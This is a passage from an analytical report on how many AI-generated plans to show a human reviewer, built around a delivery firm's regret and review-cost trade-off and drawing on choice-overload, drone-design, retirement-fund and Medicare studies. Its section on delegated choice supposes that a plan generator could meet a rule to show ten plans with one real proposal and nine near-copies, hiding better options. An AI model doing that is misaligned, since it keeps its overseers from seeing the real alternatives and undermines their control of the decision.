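The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) analysed 3.4 million recommendations of research articles. Readers were less likely to click on each recommendation when the list was longer, which the paper interprets as a sign that they quickly feel overloaded. But lists of ten got twice as many clicks as single recommendations. Each item in the longer list therefore got, on average, about a fifth as many clicks, and one would also expect a drop like this from ordinary diminishing returns.

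#### Satisfaction with sets of different sizes

Several studies find that people are happiest with a moderate number of options. Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024), in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, showed 240 students pictures of 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 mugs, with 40 students for each number. The students rated the mugs, ranked them and answered questions about the decision on a seven-point scale. The more mugs they saw, the more they agreed that there were too many options and that the choice was confusing. Satisfaction rose up to 12 mugs and then fell, and it was significantly higher at 12 than at either 4 or 24.

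The study measured satisfaction by how much students agreed with the statement "If I were to buy one mug, I would have chosen my first priority". This is closer to confidence than to pleasure, and it doesn't show whether the students found the mug they would have liked best after a year of use.

A brain-imaging study led by Elena Reutskaja at IESE Business School also found a peak at 12 options. Volunteers chose a landscape picture to print on a mug, shirt or bag from sets of 6, 12 or 24. Activity in two brain regions that help to weigh benefits and drawbacks was highest for the sets of 12. When a computer chose for them, activity did not drop for the sets of 24, which suggests that the effort of choosing had caused the drop. IESE Insight puts the ideal number at 8 to 15, depending on the person and the product, but the study tested only three set sizes and so could not locate the peak precisely.

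If the effort of comparing options limits satisfaction, satisfaction is likely to peak at a smaller number of options for delivery plans than for mugs, because 12 mugs take a minute to look over and 12 plans take 24 hours. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested AI analyses, which are closer to plans, and people found it more demanding to see several than to see one.

### Choosing among AI-generated drones

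Few experiments measure whether people pick a worse option from a larger set of AI-generated designs. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) comes closest. In it, 156 students, 29 of them drone hobbyists and the rest from an engineering course, tried to choose the best drone for each of three jobs. One job was monitoring wildfires, which required a long hover time and enough lift for cameras. The students chose among 2 designs for one job, 8 for another and 16 for the third. They made each choice once from pictures alone, once from performance figures alone and once from both.

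The researchers decided which drone was best by running each design through a flight simulator and scoring it on hover time, lift and cost. The table shows how often the students picked the top-scoring design.

| Designs shown | Random guessing | Pictures only | Figures and pictures | Figures only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11% | 64% | 97% | 57% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1% | 30% | 48% | 26% |
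| 16 | 6% | 1% | 24% | 41% | 22% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that large numbers of designs can overwhelm people, and recommend that design tools limit the number shown at once. They suggest that the larger sets exceeded the students' working memory, which can hold roughly four to seven items.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the table suggests. Scores fall partly because a random guess is right half the time with two designs but only one time in 16 with 16. We can correct for guessing by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. The corrected averages rise slightly, from 0.14 with 2 designs to 0.16 with 8 and 0.17 with 16. For students who saw only the figures, the corrected score drops from 0.94 with 2 designs to 0.40 with 8, but only to 0.37 with 16.

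That drop may have come from the problems themselves, because the job and the drones also changed with the set size. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set out to vary the number of designs. The two-design problem was easy for anyone who read the figures, because one drone hovered for twice as long as the other, lifted nearly twice as much and cost $187 less. The larger sets involved trade-offs. In the set of eight, the top-scoring drone could lift 45 kg and cost $995. About a quarter of those who saw only the figures preferred a drone that cost $623 and hovered two seconds longer but lifted only 11 kg.

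In the set of 16, the top-scoring drone had the longest hover time and the greatest lift, but cost $1,584. The second most popular choice cost $646, hovered for 28 seconds less and lifted about a quarter as much. The scoring gave equal weight to hover time, cost, maximum lift and effective lift, which is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight, so lift counted almost twice. A student who cared more about cost could reasonably have disagreed with the official answer.

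Even with a correct answer key, regret can't be calculated from a hit rate. A reviewer who always picks the better of two random plans has a hit rate of 100% and gets a plan 0.56 standard deviations above average. A reviewer who always picks the second best of 16 has a hit rate of zero but gets a plan 1.28 standard deviations above average. A better experiment would draw sets of 2, 8 and 16 plans from the same pool for the same job, give every reviewer the same amount of time and compare the values of the chosen plans.

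Presentation affected the results at least as clearly as the number of designs did. For the same two drones, adding pictures to the figures cut the hit rate from 97% to 64%, mainly because the better drone looked unusual. Many students rejected asymmetrical or odd-looking designs, and some said these would be harder to maintain or wouldn't work in reality. The students may have been right about problems the simulator left out. If they were wrong, the pictures caused selection loss that a smaller k would not have prevented.

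### AI agents choosing from longer lists

AI systems can also choose worse from longer lists. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents ordered food for customers. Each customer wanted certain dishes and features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with the restaurants' agents and accepted one offer. If the order lacked even one requested dish or feature, it was worth nothing to the customer, who still had to pay for it.

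In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, the researchers varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. The total benefit to customers was lower with 100 results than with 3, by 4.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A longer list from the same search includes everything in the shorter one, so coverage regret cannot have gone up, and the whole decline was selection loss.

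The limits of human working memory can't explain this, and most of the agents didn't contact many more restaurants when the list grew. Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but this did not improve its choices. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact restaurants that fitted the request poorly, and that the agents then accepted one of the first offers to arrive. In their tests, replying quickly gave a restaurant an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

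Bansal and colleagues think the effect may come partly from the design of their market and the limits of the agents, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. A firm that uses AI to cut 200 plans down to a few for the manager should still test that step with the full list. It can shuffle the plans and run the selection again. If the shortlist changes with the order, the AI is choosing partly by position.

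## Combining the two curves to set k

A generator should add a plan to the set as long as the reduction in expected loss outweighs the effort of reviewing the plan. That reduction usually shrinks with each added plan while the review effort per plan doesn't, so beyond some k the next plan is no longer worth adding.

### The formula for the best k

To find that k, write the regret ratio as A/k^p. A is the regret ratio when the reviewer sees one plan, and p measures how fast the ratio falls. (Under the power law from database research, p is 2/(d − 1) for d attributes.) Let V be the stakes and c the cost of reviewing one plan. Leaving selection loss aside for now,

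total loss = AV/k^p + ck

One more plan lowers the first term by about pAV/k^(p+1) and raises the second by c. The total is lowest where these two amounts are equal, which gives

k = (pAV/c)^(1/(p+1))

For the delivery firm, V is $100,000 and c is $300. If its regret ratio is 0.30/k, the best k is √(0.30 × 100,000/300), or 10. The 1/k shape comes from the database result for three attributes, and the 0.30 is an assumption, close to the 29.3% regret from showing a single plan in the quarter-circle example.

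| Plans shown (k) | Coverage regret | Review cost | Total loss | Regret removed by the last plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $300 | $30,300 | – |
| 2 | $15,000 | $600 | $15,600 | $15,000 |
| 3 | $10,000 | $900 | $10,900 | $5,000 |
| 5 | $6,000 | $1,500 | $7,500 | $1,500 |
| 7 | $4,286 | $2,100 | $6,386 | $714 |
| 10 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $333 |
| 11 | $2,727 | $3,300 | $6,027 | $273 |
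| 20 | $1,500 | $6,000 | $7,500 | $79 |

The tenth plan removes $333 of regret and is worth its $300. The eleventh removes $273 and isn't. (When the manager saw three plans in the opening example, coverage regret was $6,000 rather than $10,000, but that was a single occasion.)

At the best k, the review cost is p times the coverage regret, so the two are equal when p = 1. The firm can then compare the two to check its choice of k. If it spends $900 on reviewing and still expects to lose $10,000 because better plans were left out, it is showing too few plans.

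A small error in k adds little to the total loss. With p = 1, showing m times the best number of plans multiplies the loss by (m + 1/m)/2, so showing half or twice as many adds 25%. Showing one plan when ten would be best makes the loss about five times as large. Errors in the inputs matter even less, because the formula takes a square root. If reviewing a plan actually costs $1,200 but the firm thinks it costs $300, the firm will show ten plans when five would be best, and its total loss will be $15,000 instead of $12,000.

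The best k isn't very sensitive to the exponent either. If A stays at 0.30, the best k is 6 with two attributes, 10 with three, 14 with five and 13 with nine. When regret falls slowly, there is more left to remove, but each extra plan removes a smaller share of it. The total loss at the best k changes a lot, from about $2,600 with two attributes to $19,700 with nine.

Selection loss lowers the best k. If each extra plan adds s dollars of selection loss, the formula needs c + s in place of c. The previous section's model gives a rough estimate of s. When the manager spends two hours on each plan and makes errors as large as the real differences between plans, selection loses 29% of the best shown plan's advantage over an average one. With a standard deviation of $5,000, the loss is about $830 for two plans and $2,250 for ten. Near k = 10, the loss rises by only about $80 per plan, which lowers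 the best k from 10 to 9.

The effect is larger if reviewers rush when they have more plans to review. If each extra plan added $900 of selection loss, the best k would be 5. But showing one plan would beat showing two only if the second plan added $14,700 of selection loss.

### Other rules on the same numbers

Simpler rules give different answers for the same firm.

| Rule | k | Total loss | Above the minimum |
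|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total loss | 10 | $6,000 | – |
| Regret ratio of at most 5% | 6 | $6,800 | $800 |
| Bend in the curve, plotted up to k = 25 | 5 | $7,500 | $1,500 |
| Eight hours of reviewing | 4 | $8,700 | $2,700 |
| Customary three | 3 | $10,900 | $4,900 |

A regret target doesn't account for the cost of reviewing. A firm with a 5% target would show six plans whether each took two minutes or two days to review. If better displays cut the cost to $30 a plan, the best k would be about 32, with a total loss of $1,900, but the firm would still show six and lose $5,180.

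A time budget doesn't account for regret. The manager stops after four plans even though reviewing a fifth would remove $1,500 of regret for $300. Stopping at four is right only if reviewing a plan costs between $1,500 and $2,500, or $750 to $1,250 per hour of the manager's time. The manager's time may be worth that much when the queue is full. In that case the firm should use this opportunity cost as c, and the formula will give four without a separate budget.

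A firm that sets k at the bend in the curve leaves out both the stakes and the review cost. The bend's position also depends on where the firm ends the chart. A common method joins the two ends of the curve with a straight line and picks the point farthest below it. For a 1/k curve that runs from k = 1 to k = K, that point is at √K. The bend is therefore at 3 if the chart ends at 10, at 5 if it ends at 25, and at 14 if it covers all 200 plans.

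Showing three alternatives by custom takes no account of the particular decision. Kuksov and Villas-Boas (2009), in *When More Alternatives Lead to Less Choice*, quote a shoe salesman who learned never to show a customer more than three pairs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call a sample of three AI analyses a promising middle ground, but they tested only one, three and nine, so their study can't show whether three works better than five. For the delivery firm, three plans would be best if reviewing each one cost between $2,500 and $5,000, equivalent to 17 to 33 hours of the manager's time.

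### Why shoppers consider only a few brands

Marketing researchers derived a similar rule to explain why shoppers ignore most available brands. One survey found that people seriously considered a median of four of the more than 30 shampoos available. In *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990), a shopper expands the set from n to n + 1 brands if the expected value of the best brand rises by enough to justify the effort of considering another.

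If the brands' values are independent draws from the same bell curve, the third column of the best-of-k table gives the gains. The shopper keeps adding brands while the next gain is greater than c/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the values. For random delivery plans with a standard deviation of $5,000, c/σ is 0.06. The ninth plan adds 0.061 and the tenth 0.054, so the manager should see nine. This is close to the ten from the 0.30/k curve only by coincidence, since the curves have different shapes.

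Hauser and Wernerfelt then used the number of brands people consider to estimate the effort of considering each one. For deodorants, plastic wraps, laundry detergents and refrigerated juices, the average effort was equivalent to 0.20 to 0.25 standard deviations. At that level, a third brand is worth considering because it adds 0.28, but a fourth is not because it adds only 0.18. The predicted spread of set sizes passed a statistical test in all four categories, although the model failed the test in some larger samples. The study also inferred the effort without timing the shoppers.

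If the model is right, people consider about three deodorants because deodorants differ little compared with the effort of thinking about them. The ratio of effort to differences is only about a quarter as large for the delivery manager comparing plans, so shopping habits are a poor guide to k.

The model also suggests that a generator should judge a plan by what it adds to the set. Hauser and Wernerfelt give the example of retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of resin. It may be a poor choice for most dinners but still be worth keeping in the cellar because it is the best choice with Greek food. Similarly, a plan with a mediocre average score can be worth $300 of the manager's time if it is the best one for a manager who cares mostly about emissions.

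Both this model and the formula above treat review effort as additive. Hauser and Wernerfelt point out that memory limits could make effort rise faster than the number of brands, which would lower the best number of alternatives.

A larger pool alone is not a reason to show more alternatives. Lu, Chen and Chang (2005), in *Are More Alternatives Better for Decision-Makers*, imagine 20 options worth between 600 and 999, which the chooser can't tell apart without paying 5 to evaluate each one. The chooser does best by evaluating five or six, and expects to end up with 956.5 after costs. Adding a poor or middling 21st option lowers this to about 955, because the chooser may evaluate it instead of a better one. Adding an option worth 1,002, better than all the others, raises it to about 961. A generator that can't rank its own plans therefore doesn't help the reviewer by producing more plans of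 the same quality.

### Too few options and too many

Kuksov and Villas-Boas explain how offering too few or too many alternatives can lead people not to choose at all. In their model, shoppers' ideal products lie evenly along a line of length 1, and a seller spaces n products evenly along it. A product at distance x from a shopper's ideal is worth tx less to that shopper, and examining a product costs c. Shoppers know how many products there are but not which is which. They can examine products one at a time, pick one at random or leave. They leave if their expected loss, including the cost of examining products, is more than their ideal product would be worth.

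When c is 5% of t, the expected loss averages 0.250t with one product, 0.173t with two, 0.164t with three and 0.252t with infinitely many. Three products therefore attract more shoppers than one or two, while infinitely many attract about as few as one. Many shoppers expect a poor fit when there is only one product and a long search when there are infinitely many.

Kuksov and Villas-Boas also give an approximation for shoppers who search until they find the product closest to their ideal:

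expected loss = t/(4n) + (n − 1)(1/2 + 1/n)c

When c is small, the best n is close to √(t/(2c)). This is the formula for the best k with p = 1, where the regret from a single product is t/4 and each extra product costs about c/2. The cost is c/2 instead of c because the shopper examines, on average, about half the products before finding the closest one.

In the model, no shopper gives up partway through. Each unsuitable product a shopper rules out makes the remaining ones more promising, so if it was worthwhile to start, it is worthwhile to continue. Overloaded shoppers never start, which fits the Alibaba customers who didn't click on any products in the message.

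The result depends on the products being evenly spaced. If they are at independent random positions and shoppers can stop whenever they like, having more products never hurts (see "Showing options in stages instead of fixing k"). A generator that picks plans to suit different preferences is closer to the evenly spaced case.

The best number also depends on the shopper. When examining products takes little enough effort, shoppers near the middle of the line do best with one product, since a seller with only one will put it in the middle. Those near the ends do best with three, the largest number in that comparison. If the delivery manager's earlier choices reflect ordinary priorities, the generator can show fewer plans. It can also label the plans "cheapest", "fastest" and "lowest emissions", which would save the manager much of the searching these shoppers have to do.

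### Estimating k for a real generator

A firm doesn't need to assume a power law. It can measure both curves:

1. Draw several thousand sets of weights for cost, speed and emissions that are consistent with the manager's earlier choices.
2. Have the generator pick a set of plans for every k, and average the regret over the weights.
3. Log how long the manager takes to review sets of different sizes, and convert the time to money.
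4. Add the two curves, and take the smallest k whose total is within about 10% of the lowest.

For the second step, Zeighami and Wong propose Greedy-Shrink, which starts with the whole pool and repeatedly removes the candidate whose removal raises average regret least. A single run therefore produces a set for every k. In the example with four hotels and four travellers, it removes the Intercontinental, then the Holiday Inn, then the Hilton. The average regret ratio rises from 0 to 2.5%, then 8%, then 36%, and each remaining set is the best of its size. Greedy-Shrink also found the best sets in their tests on small datasets. Checking every set of 5 from a pool of 100 took their computer more than 50 hours.

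For 10,000 draws, Zeighami and Wong's formula gives a margin of error of 0.03. At stakes of $100,000, that is $3,000, as much as the entire coverage regret at k = 10. Cutting the margin to 0.01 takes about 90,000 draws. The actual error should be much smaller than this margin, though, because regret ratios lie between 0 and 1. If they average 0.03, their standard deviation is at most 0.17, so the standard error for 10,000 draws is at most 0.0017, or $170.

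In the third step, the firm has to vary k. If the manager always reviews three plans, the firm can't tell from the log how much time goes to reading the brief and how much to each plan, or whether comparisons take longer as the set grows. These details affect the best k, which falls from 10 to 8 if the manager compares every pair of plans and spends ten minutes on each pair.

In the last step, the firm should add the two curves at every k instead of stopping the first time another plan fails to lower the total. Stopping there is safe with average regret and Greedy-Shrink, because each extra plan then removes no more regret than the one before, but worst-case regret can level off and then fall again, as it did in the data-centre experiment. *Efficient Processing of k-regret Minimization Queries with Theoretical Guarantees* (2021) explains that worst-case regret lacks submodularity, the mathematical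 property that guarantees diminishing returns. Lu and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which every extra option adds more than the one before, and find that the chooser should then evaluate either all of the options or none.

For the delivery firm, the smallest k within 10% of the lowest total is 7. Showing seven plans instead of ten saves the manager six hours but raises the calculated loss by $386. The firm has a reason to prefer the lower end of the range because selection loss is hard to measure and usually rises with k.

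### Objections to the calculation

#### Adding a worst case to an average

The 1/k shape comes from theorems about worst-case regret, while $300 is an average cost. Adding worst-case regret to an average cost gives only an upper limit on the average loss, so the firm should use average regret when it can.

Using the wrong curve does limited harm here. If average regret is a third of the worst case, as on the quarter circle, A is 0.10 and the best k is 6, with a total loss of $3,467. A firm that used the worst-case curve instead would show ten plans and lose $4,000. If a very bad outcome would be intolerable, the firm can rule out every k whose worst-case regret is too high, then choose the remaining k with the lowest average total loss.

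#### Relying on the generator's own scores

The second, more serious objection is that the regret curve compares plans using the generator's scores, which may be wrong. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses a related problem in a model of agents that produce variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the evaluation has the wrong target, generating more variants only makes the agents approach that target faster. Their measured performance improves, but their true loss doesn't go to zero. Similarly, if a delivery firm's fuel model is faulty, calculated regret could fall towards zero while the generator discards the best plans.

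The manager can correct some of this, for example by noticing that a fuel estimate looks wrong, but only for the plans on the list. The firm can test the scores by occasionally giving one place on the list to a plan drawn at random from the rest of the pool, which costs about $300 each time. If the manager picks these plans more often than the scores predict, the true regret curve is higher than the calculated one.

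#### Preferences missing from the model

If the scores leave out something that matters, such as whether drivers will accept a route, some regret may remain no matter how many plans the manager sees. The regret ratio is then f + A/k^p, where f is the part that extra plans don't reduce.

A constant floor doesn't change the best k. With a floor of 5%, ten plans are still best for the delivery firm, but the total loss is $11,000 instead of $6,000. The k needed to meet a regret target is much more sensitive to the floor. The firm would need 15 plans to reach its 5% target with a floor of 3%, and no number of plans would be enough with a floor of 5%.

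Lowering the floor can be worth more than adding plans. Showing ten plans instead of five lowers the total loss by $1,500. Asking the manager what the scores leave out would save $5,000 if it removed a 5% floor.

### Who should set the rule

A generator that chooses k also decides how many alternatives the manager doesn't see. Economists study a similar problem, in which a *principal* lets an *agent* with different preferences pick a project. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) describes a principal who can check the project that the agent picks but doesn't know what else was available. This is relevant even if the generator has no aims of its own, because scores that give fuel cost too much weight will also steer the choice away from what the manager wants.

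The working version of the paper, by Armstrong and Vickers (2008), uses the example of a regulator who decides which company mergers to approve and wants to maximize the total gain to companies and consumers. If the regulator approves every merger with a positive total gain, a company with two possible mergers will propose the more profitable one, even if the other has a larger total gain. If the regulator instead approves only mergers that don't harm consumers, the company may have to propose the better one. But the regulator will then sometimes block a worthwhile merger when the company has no alternative.

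Armstrong and Vickers prove that the principal should refuse some projects that are worth having, and in most cases should refuse more of them when the agent has more to choose from. In one example, a project's value to the principal is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. If the agent has two projects on average, the principal should accept the kind the agent likes best only if it is worth at least 0.33. If the agent has 50 on average, the threshold rises to 0.93. By the same reasoning, a manager who is shown a single plan from a pool of 200 should approve it only if it is much better than doing nothing.

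Eligibility rules of this kind must be set before the agent makes its proposal. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) studies principals who announce in advance which solutions they will accept. A fixed emissions limit would be one such rule for the delivery firm.

Letting the agent make several proposals also helps, but what the principal can guarantee against an agent with different interests grows slowly with the number of proposals. In *Delegated Online Search* (2022), options arrive one at a time over n rounds, and the agent may propose up to k of them. The principal can guarantee a share on the order of k/n of what a perfect search would yield, and in some cases no fixed rule can guarantee more. For 10 proposals in 200 rounds, that is on the order of 5%. To get this guarantee, the principal considers only k consecutive rounds and requires a proposal in each, so the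 agent can't hold back options the principal would prefer. The delivery manager should do much better if the generator's scores are roughly right.

The principal could also demand to see every project. Armstrong and Vickers note that this fails if the principal doesn't know how many there are, or if the agent can invent extra ones. A firm can avoid the first problem by logging every plan in the pool. The second remains, because a generator can meet a requirement to show ten plans with one serious proposal and nine slightly worse copies of it. The firm therefore needs to set k itself, specify how much the plans must differ, and have someone check the log for good plans the generator left out.

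## Whether k should rise with the stakes

The formula for the best k implies that a firm that sets k itself should show more plans when the stakes are higher. If the delivery decision is worth $400,000 instead of $100,000, each extra plan removes four times as much regret and still costs $300 to review, so the best k doubles from 10 to 20. The twentieth plan then removes $316 of regret, which is more than its review cost, while the twenty-first removes only $286. A firm that kept showing ten plans would have a total loss of $15,000 instead of $12,000.

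The best k grows as the cube root of the stakes when there are two attributes, as the square root when there are three, and as the two-thirds power when there are five. The next table assumes, as before, that a single plan leaves a regret ratio of 0.30 and that each plan costs $300 to review.

| Attributes (d) | Best k at $25,000 | At $100,000 | At $400,000 | At $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
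| 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 14 | 34 | 63 |

With two attributes, regret falls so fast that a few more plans bring the gain from the next plan back down to $300, but with five attributes it takes many more.

Selection loss also grows with the stakes, so the best k rises less than it otherwise would. Suppose the standard deviation of the plans' values also quadruples, from $5,000 to $20,000, and the manager still spends two hours on each plan. With three attributes, the best k then rises from 9 to 16 instead of from 10 to 20.

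### When higher stakes call for closer checks

The main argument against raising k is that the cost per plan may rise above $300 as the stakes increase. A manager who would spend two hours on a $100,000 plan might spend eight on a $400,000 plan, at a cost of $1,200. The formula depends only on the ratio of the stakes to the cost per plan, so the best k is still 10. The firm spends four times as much on reviewing, and the whole increase pays for more time on each plan.

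Whether the cost per plan rises in proportion to the stakes depends on the kind of check. In Lijo's model of checking, the best amount of time to spend checking grows only with the logarithm of the loss from a missed error. If the manager takes 30 minutes on average to find an error, quadrupling that loss adds about 42 minutes of checking per plan. The cost per plan rises to $404, and the best k is 17.

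Other checks, such as a legal opinion or a week's trial with a few vans, are large and can't be scaled down. If the firm tests every plan this way, the cost per plan could easily quadruple. If it tests only the manager's favourite, the trial is a one-off cost and doesn't affect the best k.

The manager may also have no extra hours to give. In the model that divides a fixed time among the plans, higher stakes multiply the value of every plan by the same factor, so the best k with four hours is still seven. Higher stakes can lower k if they raise the minimum time needed to check each plan. If that minimum rises from two hours to five, a manager with 20 hours can review only four plans instead of ten.

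*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) analyses the similar problem of how long to think before acting. Its decision-maker chooses between two actions by imagining a few possible outcomes, called samples, and taking the action that does better in most of them. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, each action takes one second, and each correct choice earns $1. Guessing at random allows 100 decisions and earns about $50. Taking a one-second sample before each decision allows only 50 decisions, which earn at most $50.

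If mistakes cost as much as correct choices earn, a single sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. Paying $100 for each correct choice instead of $1 wouldn't change the best number of samples, because it would multiply the earnings of every strategy by 100. A sample is an imagined outcome rather than an option on a list, so these numbers don't translate directly into k.

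People seem to sample more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues used data from 25 published studies, in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would come next, to estimate how many samples people were using. These estimates correlated with the stakes at 0.61 (on logarithmic scales). However, the stakes were only cents, and the studies differed in many other ways.

### Dividing a reviewer's time among decisions

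When time is fixed, k should depend on how much a decision is worth compared with the others that need the same reviewer. Suppose the manager has two decisions, worth $100,000 and $400,000, and 30 hours for reviewing, enough for 15 plans. Both decisions have three attributes, so the regret for each is 0.30V/k, and one more plan reduces it by about 0.30V/k².

The best split makes that gain equal for the two decisions, because otherwise the manager could do better by moving a plan's worth of time from one to the other. The gains are equal when k is proportional to the square root of V. The square roots of the stakes are in the ratio 1 to 2, so the manager reviews 5 plans for the lower-stakes decision and 10 for the higher-stakes one.

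| Split of 15 plans | Regret, $100,000 decision | Regret, $400,000 decision | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 12 (in proportion to the stakes) | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 5 and 10 (in proportion to their square roots) | $6,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| 7 and 8 (nearly equal) | $4,286 | $15,000 | $19,286 |

By the same calculation, once the manager has reviewed 5 plans for one decision and 10 for the other, one more plan for either would reduce regret by at least $1,000 and take two hours to review. The firm should therefore pay for more reviewing if it can get it for less than about $500 an hour.

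If review times differ, k should be proportional to the square root of V/c. The two decisions should get the same number of plans if each plan for the larger decision takes four times as long to review. With other numbers of attributes, the powers given earlier lead to splits of 6 and 9 plans for two attributes, and 4 and 11 for five.

Small decisions can take up most of a reviewer's time under this rule. Suppose the manager has one decision worth $400,000, 16 worth $25,000 each, and time to review 40 plans. The large decision should get eight plans and each small one should get two. The small decisions together are worth the same as the large one, but they take 32 of the 40 plans. This is because the second plan for a small decision removes more regret than the ninth for the large one.

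### Hidden flaws

The regret curve leaves out the risk that a high-stakes decision goes badly wrong. Suppose each plan shown has an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw that the manager won't notice, and that the flaw makes the plan look better than all the sound ones. The manager then picks a flawed plan whenever the set contains one. The chance of this is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is 5.9% with three plans and 18.3% with ten.

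The next table adds this risk to the earlier calculation for three attributes. It assumes that choosing a flawed plan costs the firm an amount equal to the stakes, on top of the ordinary regret.

| Plans shown (k) | Chance of choosing a flawed plan | Total loss, stakes of $100,000 | Total loss, stakes of $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | $32,300 | $128,300 |
| 3 | 5.9% | $16,781 | $64,423 |
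| 4 | 7.8% | $16,463 | $62,253 |
| 5 | 9.6% | $17,108 | $63,932 |
| 10 | 18.3% | $24,293 | $88,171 |
| 20 | 33.2% | $40,739 | $144,957 |

The best k is 4 at both levels of stakes. Higher stakes multiply the regret that another plan removes, but they also multiply the expected damage from a possible flaw in that plan, so the two stay in proportion. Even if reviewing were free, the best k would be 4. If the flaw rate were 0.2% instead of 2%, the best k would rise from 8 to 11 as the stakes quadrupled, and it could never exceed 12.

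It is reasonable to assume that a flaw makes a plan look best when the flaw is an omission, such as ignoring drivers' rest breaks, which makes a plan look fast. The assumption is not reasonable when the flaw is unrelated to how good the plan looks, such as using a depot that is about to close. The chance of choosing a flawed plan is then 2% for any k. If the manager can spot the flaw, a larger set is safer because it is more likely to include a sound plan.

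The calculation also assumes that flaws are independent and don't affect which plans the generator shows. If all the plans rely on the same faulty road map, they are all flawed, and showing fewer doesn't help. If a flaw causes both the generator and the manager to overrate a plan, even k = 1 is dangerous, because a pool of 200 plans has a 98% chance of containing at least one flawed plan, and the generator would rank it first.

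### The right to reject every plan

If all the plans shown share a flaw, a manager can avoid it only if allowed to reject them all and either keep the current schedule or ask for a new set. Asking for a new set takes about the same effort whatever the stakes, but the damage it may prevent grows with them, so the right to reject matters most when the stakes are high.

Suppose the manager gives the favourite a final check that catches 90% of serious flaws, and keeps the current schedule if it finds one. In the $400,000 decision, keeping the current schedule costs the firm $60,000. With ten plans, the check cuts the chance of running a flawed plan from 18.3% to 1.8%. The expected loss from flaws drops from about $73,000 to about $17,000, including the cost of keeping the current schedule when the check finds a flaw. A final check that took three working days would cost $3,600.

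The right to reject also makes it safer to show more plans. In this example, it raises the best k from 4 to 8 and cuts the total loss at the best k from about $62,000 to about $31,000, not counting the cost of the final check.

### Retirement funds

Few experiments vary both the number of options and the stakes. IESE's *Choice* (2009) suggests that people facing a serious decision want to see more options but find choosing more stressful, because they worry about regretting a mistake. Studies of real financial decisions can at least show what happens when people choose from long lists with high stakes.

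*How Much Choice is Too Much?* (Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang, 2003) studied 401(k) plans, in which American employees invest part of their pay in funds for retirement. It used 2001 records for 793,794 employees in 647 plans run by Vanguard, which offered between 2 and 59 funds. Participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds, after adjusting for pay, age, employer contributions and other differences. The estimated participation rate was 75% with two funds and about 60% with 59.

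Staying out can be expensive, since employees lose a tax advantage and often an employer contribution. But the employers decided how many funds to offer, so firms with long lists may have differed in ways not shown in the records. Like the jam experiment, the study measured whether people chose anything, not how well they chose.

Those who did take part seem to have ignored most of a long list. Jiang and Huberman, in *Offering Versus Choice by 401(k) Plan Participants*, found that people typically used three or four funds whether their plan offered 4 or 59. Some choice may still be better than none. *Choice and Other Determinants of Employee Contributions to Defined Contribution Plans* found, using a 1992 survey, that employees contributed substantially more when they could choose their investments.

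### Medicare drug plans

Medicare Part D, a US programme that began in 2006, lets older people choose among private insurance plans for prescription drugs. *Choice Inconsistencies Among the Elderly* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2009) reports that the typical person had about 40 plans to choose from, and that the vast majority chose one when another would have given them better protection at a lower cost.

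Experiments with smaller sets suggest that list length is part of the problem. In *Physician Trainees’ Decision Making and Information Processing*, Barnes, Hanoch and colleagues (2013) asked 70 medical students and junior doctors to pick a drug plan for an imaginary friend, once from three plans and once from nine. Participants uncovered one piece of information at a time by moving the mouse over a grid.

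| | Three plans | Nine plans |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the cheapest plan | 67.3% | 32.8% |
| Average extra cost per year, compared with the cheapest plan | $60.00 | $128.51 |
| Average time on each piece of information | 0.91 s | 0.79 s |

Guessing explains only part of the difference. With the correction used for the drone experiment, the score still falls from 0.51 with three plans to 0.24 with nine. The participants were also good with numbers, averaging 10.4 out of 11 on a numeracy test. *Choosing the Right Medicare Prescription Drug Plan* reports a similar result for 150 people, whose odds of finding the cheapest plan were a quarter as high with nine plans as with three. The average loss was $48.71.

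These experiments measured selection loss but not coverage regret. Barnes and colleagues compared each choice with the cheapest plan in the same set, and the average extra cost was $68.51 higher with nine plans than with three. If the cheapest of the nine had cost $68.51 less than the cheapest of the three, the friend would have paid the same on average with either set. The friend also wanted a company he could trust, so the cheapest plan wasn't necessarily the best one.

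A better display may help without shortening the list. *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans?*, a review of the evidence, describes three randomized experiments in which people made hypothetical choices. Participants were more likely to choose cheaper plans when they saw one personal estimate of annual cost instead of separate premiums, deductibles and co-payments.

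People can also correct a bad choice if they get to choose again. *Medicare Part D Plans* (Chicago Policy Review, 2015) summarizes research by Ketcham and colleagues, who found that half of those who enrolled between 2006 and 2009 had switched plans at least once by 2010, and that enrollees as a whole saved money over time. A delivery firm that can change its routes next month has less at stake in each choice than one that signs a five-year lease on a fleet of vans, even if the annual sums are the same.

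### How many alternatives managers consider

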